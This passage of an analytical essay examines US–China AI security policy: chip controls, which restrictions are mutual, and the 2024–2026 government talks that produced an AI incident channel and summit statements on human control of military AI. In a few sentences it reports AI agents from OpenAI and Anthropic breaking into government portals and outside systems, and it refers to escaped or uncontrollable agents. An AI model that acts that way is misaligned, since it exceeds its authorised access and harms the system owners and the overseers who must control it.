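Bartley emphasizes American pressure more. For years, Beijing let provinces and companies compete to build AI industries, which worked while companies could buy foreign chips. When American export bans cut off the supply, industry and local subsidies could not replace it. Central planners then took closer control of the most exposed parts of the industry, such as processors, memory and computing power. Local governments kept more freedom where growth and market incentives mattered most.

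He dates the shift towards central coordination to 2022, but one of his two supporting documents, a plan for data centres, came out in 2021, before the broad chip controls. The United States had already restricted sales to Huawei by then, so the plan could still have been a reaction to American policy, but not to the chip controls, which fit his argument best.

The H20 case is a better test because Washington loosened a control instead of tightening one. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. If Chinese policy were mainly a reaction to American restrictions, officials should have welcomed the chips, or at least left companies free to buy them. They may have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again. That fear would still be a reaction to the United States, but no single concession could remove it. They may also have wanted to protect demand for Chinese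 chips, as Zeng's emphasis on domestic goals would suggest.

Zeng probably gives the better explanation of why the policy persists, and Bartley of why it became so urgent and where central control tightened. Their accounts overlap, since Zeng had already included foreign rivalry among the causes and Bartley cites Zeng's work on securitization. Neither says much about frontier risk. Both explain why a government wants to control an industry, and TC260's experts can worry about self-replicating models for quite different reasons.

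Zeng also warned that security language could turn China inward and damage both its AI industry and its ambition to lead. The 2026 measures make this look more likely than it did in 2021. Chinese models have won users abroad because they are cheap and capable, and many are open. If Beijing closed off the best ones, companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai would lose some of those users, and China would have less to offer the developing countries it has courted through WAICO.

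His argument about mobilisation also applies to Washington. In January 2025 Trump named China as a competitor while promising to use emergency declarations to speed up construction for AI. "We have an emergency," he said. "We have to get this stuff built." Trump was naming a threat and claiming exceptional powers to meet it, which is closer to the textbook case of securitization than most Chinese statements are. In proposing its Manhattan Project, the commission likewise asked Congress for money and contracts and cited China as the reason.

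### Which measures are mutual

A measure counts as mutual if it would lose its purpose without the rival state. Whether a measure meets this test is less certain for the Chinese measures whose official reasons are not public.

| Measure | Reason given or reported | Role of the other country | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–2026 | Military and other threatening uses of American computing power | China is the main target | Mutual |
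| US limits on Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | A way around cyber safeguards; use by foreign military intelligence | China is one of several countries covered by the legal grounds | Mostly parallel |
| US tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Misuse of capable models | None needed | Parallel |
| US study of Party talking points in Chinese models | Censorship and foreign influence | China is the whole subject | Mutual |
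| Chinese pressure against the H20, 2025 | Alleged backdoors | The CAC cited American lawmakers | Mutual |
| Chinese drive for domestic chips, since 2014 | Dependence on foreign suppliers | American controls made it urgent | Mutual, with older roots |
| Manus order and rules on overseas deals, 2026 | Control of technology, data and investment | Meta is American, but the rules cover other countries too | Mixed |
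| Chinese limits on foreign access to models, under discussion | Keeping leading AI in the country | Officials fear Mythos and American use of it | Probably mutual |

The entry on Chinese model limits is the least certain. Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Such worries would explain a wish to build a Chinese equivalent and keep it secret. The American limits of June may have given China an example to copy, but they can't have started the process, because the Manus order and the legal experts' proposal both came earlier.

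The two countries also justify their restrictions differently. Chinese officials cite American restrictions to justify their own, but American officials rarely cite Chinese ones. They cite China's armed forces, intelligence services and ambition to lead in AI. The American case for controlling Nvidia's chips would therefore stay the same even if Beijing dropped its objections to them. To change that case, China would have to promise something about military use, and checking the promise would require examining what its computers are doing.

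This makes the restrictions hard to negotiate away, even though they are mutual. When Washington made a concession on the H20 in 2025, Beijing grew more suspicious of the chip. Each side now also has companies that benefit from protection and officials whose job is to enforce it.

The American tests for weapons and cyber capability depend much less on the relationship between the two countries. Both governments have their own reasons to find out whether a model could help a terrorist, and they can do so without giving up chips or licences. This favours cooperation, but the technology restrictions still hinder it. Biden told agencies to protect model weights as critical technical information that foreign states want to steal. If China makes leaks of AI technology a national security offence, a Chinese researcher may hesitate to tell a foreign colleague how a model failed a test. Travel curbs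 could prevent the two from meeting in person.

### Who overstretches national security

Beijing says that only Washington overstretches national security. Neither government offers a test for overstretch, so it helps to ask whether any given restriction addresses a specific danger, mainly affects those who pose it, and ends when the danger does.

American policy does badly on these questions in several places. If national security requires unchallenged technological dominance, then any good Chinese model is a threat, even one that only translates novels. This is very close to the absolute security that Beijing complains about. The chip controls address a real military concern, but they cover nearly all advanced computing by Chinese companies, bind firms in Malaysia and Brazil, and have no stated condition for ending. The limits on Fable and Mythos do better because they concerned a particular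 capability and ended quickly, although they cut off many people who posed no danger.

China's Manus order and its talks about foreign access, as Reuters described them, were reportedly meant to keep valuable technology in the country. Neither concerned a model that could hurt anyone. Under the Party's maxim that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, every foreign restriction on Chinese technology becomes a security threat. Trump's demand for dominance works in much the same way.

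Beijing's position became harder to defend in the summer of 2026. Xi called on other countries to oppose overstretching nine days after Reuters reported the Commerce Ministry's talks. In September Chen listed export controls and closed-source products as tools of technological monopoly, while his own government was considering both. China could reply that it has not yet adopted the limits, and that Washington restricted technology first and on a larger scale. Both points are fair, but they support only the weaker claim that Washington overstretches more than Beijing, not that Washington alone does it.

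The same three questions could help negotiators avoid exchanging accusations. The two governments might begin with a model whose weights would help untrained people make a biological weapon. Withholding those weights would address a specific danger, would affect Chinese and American developers alike, and could end if researchers found a reliable way to remove the dangerous knowledge. American officials already treat biological risk as a reason to test models before release, and Chinese legal experts have proposed barring the release of the most sensitive ones. Each government could therefore defend such a limit at home without accepting the other's view of who started the restrictions.

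## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024–2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The agreement, their most practical on AI safety so far, came out of talks that began in 2024 and then stalled. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, so readers have to distinguish what both confirm from what only one has stated.

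| Meeting | Confirmed by both | Stated by one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks and governance | US: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | China: the relationship also rests on "respect" |
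| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI that meets in November; a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | US: humans in military decisions; "joint guardrails". China: Xi asked that AI stay under human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans reported that they had compared approaches to AI safety with the Chinese and raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese reported that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and backed the UN as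 the main channel for AI governance. No second round followed before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima that November. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, describes this as the forerunner of what Trump and Xi discussed two years later. Xi's agreement was the new development, since the United States had already made the commitment on its own in 2022.

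The statement required little of either government, since neither had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. It also covered only the decision to launch, not AI warning systems that might wrongly report incoming missiles to a president. It is still the best-documented commitment in the series of talks, and the only one about a specific use of AI that both governments have put in writing.

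### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said he and Xi would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials use the same phrase but put "respect" before fairness and reciprocity.

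Opinions differed on what the visit had done for AI. The Fudan researchers thought it had helped move discussion of AI into a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggested that Beijing mainly wanted to prolong the trade truce, buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and predicted that later meetings would be about "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks", which turned out to be a fair description of the autumn.

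The next step came during trade talks in New York on 20 September, when China's vice-premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, at the end of a notice about economic consultations. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes He and Bessent as the chairs of the first AI dialogue and says that their teams agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. China's Commerce Ministry also called it the first, although the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

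Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva meeting, but the move put He and Bessent, who negotiate tariffs, in charge. Unlike the Geneva track, the two have direct access to their leaders and a regular schedule of meetings. They are also the officials best placed to trade a concession on safety for one on chips.

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Both governments then confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China included both the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point consensus, alongside tariff cuts and a trade council. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major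 breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave more detail about the agenda, saying that future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). His list included nearly all the frontier risks, although the US administration's own AI strategy had put dominance first.

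### Two names for the dialogue

The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and named the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers the term and wrote that Xi seemed to like it.

China's Foreign Ministry neither accepted nor rejected the American term, saying that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects" the American wording. Two days later, its spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", which had been China's name for the Geneva talks. Beijing was therefore treating the forum as a continuation of those talks, while Bessent calls it new.

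Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue does not limit its agenda. AI researchers generally use the word for a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and a dialogue about such systems would be narrow and deal mostly with loss of control. The dispute is about whose vocabulary the other side accepts, and it could still make it harder for the two governments to write a joint text.

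Guo's other, more substantive point was that the UN should have a central role in building "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system". Nothing both governments confirmed in September includes such a role, and the United States has stayed out of WAICO.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify its use, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left unclear who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in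 principle to explore a notification mechanism, whereas both governments had announced in September that they would establish the channel.

The most detailed Chinese account of the open questions is Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to state television. A person involved in the negotiations told its writers that the two sides planned to work on specifics in November. They reported three possible subjects:

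- a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- rules for notification, covering which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if a government fails to report;
- a wider framework in which China takes full part and more countries are heard.

Definitions come first because they determine which incidents a government must report. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* mentions OpenAI agents that broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages. The agents had not touched a Chinese system, so Washington would not have had to warn Beijing under a rule that covered only damage to the other country. It would have had to under a rule that covered dangerous behaviour by a model, because the same agents might have tried a Chinese site next.

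A rule based on behaviour gives earlier warnings, but it would require a government to tell its main rival about a weakness at one of its leading companies. A rule based on damage avoids this, though the warning might arrive after the victims had noticed the attack. Even a late warning would be useful, because the victims could learn from it that nobody had ordered the attack.

The penalties that Yuyuan Tantian calls for when a government does not report an incident would be hard to apply, because if the incident never leaves the laboratory, the other government will not know that a report was due. The channel will therefore probably work best for incidents that both sides would learn about anyway.

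The two militaries' talks are further along than the AI talks. Defence officials agree on what a near-collision is, while the AI negotiators have yet to define an incident. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that a second working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. However, progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents was slow.

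### Bessent's speech of 10 November and the Chinese replies

At a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also said the two countries were establishing the direct channel for warnings. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能* (2026) reported that he wanted AI to be a focus of the coming meeting in Shenzhen.

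An exchange on testing could be more useful than the channel, because tests can find a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. It would also cover the weapons and cyberattack risks that China's mandatory content test leaves out. So far, however, the exchange is only something the American side expects. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner about expanding cooperation on trade, technology and people-to-people contacts. In Phoenix TV's report of his remarks, he did not respond to the point about testing.

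Over the following week, Chinese officials and state media supported dialogue and complained about restrictions. China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports, in the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told visiting American party representatives that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and oppose excessive securitization, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

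Three days later a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. In China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning replied, without threatening the summit, that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it.

Testing before release has some support in the Chinese press. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

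### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". The Straits Times, describing the same readout, wrote "AI safety risks". Both "security" and "safety" are fair translations of *anquan*.

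Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese readout did not mention chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the omission was not surprising, because Beijing wanted to emphasise the general direction of relations.

Trump, by contrast, said in his speech to the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, although he also called for care with its "bad elements". Back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would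 apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

Trump may have changed his mind on the flight home, but his statements are also consistent with rejecting rules from an international body while accepting a deal between two leaders. In that case, his disagreement with Xi is largely about the UN and does not rule out bilateral talks.

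In a television interview on the same day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

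His two sentences describe different rules. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first, because it fires without waiting for a person. It might well comply with the second, since one interception is hardly a major military action. Centrum.cz raised the related question of whether a commander must confirm each strike or only approve the operation.

Only the American side has claimed this agreement. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Xi may well have agreed with the general idea, which is close to his own language and to the 2024 nuclear statement, but that would not mean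 he had accepted a rule for the Chinese armed forces.

Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council in Washington, told VOA that such a rule would matter because China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries do. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations. He wanted the two countries to work through concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war "before paying a terrible price".

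### Whether the dialogue has met

The Chinese Commerce Ministry and United Daily News count the September talks in New York as the first session. The White House seems to have done the same, since it promised the *next* meeting by November.

United Daily News reported that this next meeting would take place on 27 November. On 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month. By early December, no report that it had taken place seems to have appeared. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the session. Without a public account, outsiders cannot tell whether they have settled any of the questions about the incident channel.

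The G20 summit in Miami had not yet added anything to the talks on AI either. On 3 December The Korea Times described the year's fourth Trump–Xi meeting, due to take place there, as still days away, and Reuters had placed it in mid-December. AI will have to compete with trade for attention there, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### The case for more room in Chinese framing

Some of what Chinese officials say about AI should make agreement with the United States easier. Xi has called for human control of AI, most recently in Shenzhen, and Chinese diplomats say countries can be secure only together. The Chinese state's power to give orders to its companies should also help.

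When the general secretary has publicly asked for something, a Chinese official who works on it with Americans has some political cover. In Shenzhen, Xi's words also gave negotiators more to work with than Trump's speech did. But the phrase "human control" does not commit China to anything specific. Most of the specific proposals on the public record have come from Bessent, who named runaway agents, biological weapons and testing before release. The Chinese proposals on grading and notification are nearly as specific, though they reached the public through a social media account and an unnamed source.

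Common-security language has had less effect on the talks. Guo and Mao used it to argue for the UN and against exclusive groups, but neither demand is part of what both governments have confirmed. The two governments can hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warnings without sharing an idea of humanity's security, as long as each prefers an early warning to a late one.

The Chinese state's power over companies, which already covers chatbot launches and incident reports, is a more practical advantage. Authority over American companies is more divided. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. Still, the federal government can act quickly when it wants to, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. China's advantage also remains theoretical until Beijing tells its laboratories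 which incidents to report for the channel, and it has announced no such instruction.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, offered a version of the optimistic view that relies less on doctrine. Before the Washington summit, he told AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that both powers were "developing a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks". Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, agreed that the two countries' safety concerns are more similar than different. Bessent's list and the Chinese agenda for November support their view, since both include models that escape control.

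### The case against

Sceptics expect secrecy to make the channel ineffective, because Chinese doctrine puts political security first. Xu told AFP that in China safety issues "don't get litigated or go viral in public", so outsiders have fewer ways to learn that something went wrong.

The talks have not tested this yet, as no alert is known to have passed between the two governments. Chinese state media discussed deadlines and consequences for failing to report, which is mildly encouraging. Secrecy is also a problem on the American side. American officials would hesitate to tell Beijing that a leading American model had gained access to government systems, and the company's lawyers would probably advise against it too.

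A second objection is that China will cooperate on safety only if Washington lifts its technology controls. According to Sun, China fears that security may be "used as a tool to restrict its technological development". The *China Daily* editorial and Wang Yi's remarks both discussed AI cooperation alongside complaints about American restrictions or securitization.

Yet China's conduct has so far been more flexible than its rhetoric. In September it accepted the dialogue and the channel while the chip controls remained in force. In November the United States tightened the controls, and three days later Xi still asked Trump to work with him on AI risks. If China required the controls to be lifted first, either moment would have been a natural time to insist on it.

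This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the report from 27 November is missing. If Beijing postponed the session because of the new chip rule, the link is stronger than Xi's words in Shenzhen suggest. If the officials met as planned, the case for a strict link is very weak.

American officials have tried to ease the underlying fear. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in early December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". But Bessent said after Shenzhen that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The first claim is wrong, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems that summer. Bessent also told Beijing, in effect, that Washington regards its lead over China as a safety measure, which is what Sun says worries China.

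The third objection, that China refuses to slow AI development, is correct, but the US government refuses too. When Trump was asked about the American laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he replied, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way." None of the confirmed terms from the meetings would delay a training run or a release in either country.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "a general-purpose technology, not a 'god-in-a-box'", more like electricity or the car, and "ultimately manageable through regulation". A government with this view has little reason to stop development but good reason to want safety tests and accident reports, as with cars. If Tse is right, a pause looks unlikely and Bessent's proposal on testing looks fairly promising.

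### Incidents and summits

On another view, framing hardly matters, because the two governments acted when AI incidents frightened them and a summit gave them a deadline. The timing supports this. Xi had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for human control, seven months before the Geneva meeting, but that meeting led to no progress. China's framing was much the same in 2026, so it can't explain why the talks progressed then.

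The behaviour of AI systems had changed, and so had the number of meetings between the leaders. Tse listed jumps in capability, "warning shots" and the automation of AI development as reasons the subject had risen up Beijing's agenda. AFP also reported that a small team in California had used AI to build a worm that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. This gave Chinese officials a concrete example of a threat to China. Two weeks before the Washington summit, the minister of state security had published his warning about AI-driven cyberattacks. On the American side, WGCU connected Trump's announcement of guardrails with a series of technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director.

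Leaders at summits also favor agreements they can announce quickly. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that both sides might prefer to start with something easy, and he counted AI among the hard subjects. A channel with no agreed threshold and no named staff is about the easiest AI agreement two leaders can reach, and it lets both show results while their officials put off the harder issues.

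But incidents and deadlines explain only part of what the governments agreed. The 2024 nuclear statement also came from a summit, but it preceded the incidents. The 2026 incidents could also have supported much stronger measures, such as joint inspections or the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive wanted. The governments chose to exchange information, which lets both keep developing AI without admitting foreigners to their laboratories. Their ideas of security seem to have mattered much more to what they left out than to when they agreed, and the American framing was about as restrictive in this respect as the Chinese one.

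Sun told The Straits Times that frequent summits are worth having when they build institutions that "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". For AI, this would mean that an engineer in Beijing or San Francisco who notices an escaped agent knows which official to call, and that this official has the authority to warn the other country without first consulting the president. Neither government has publicly named such an official.
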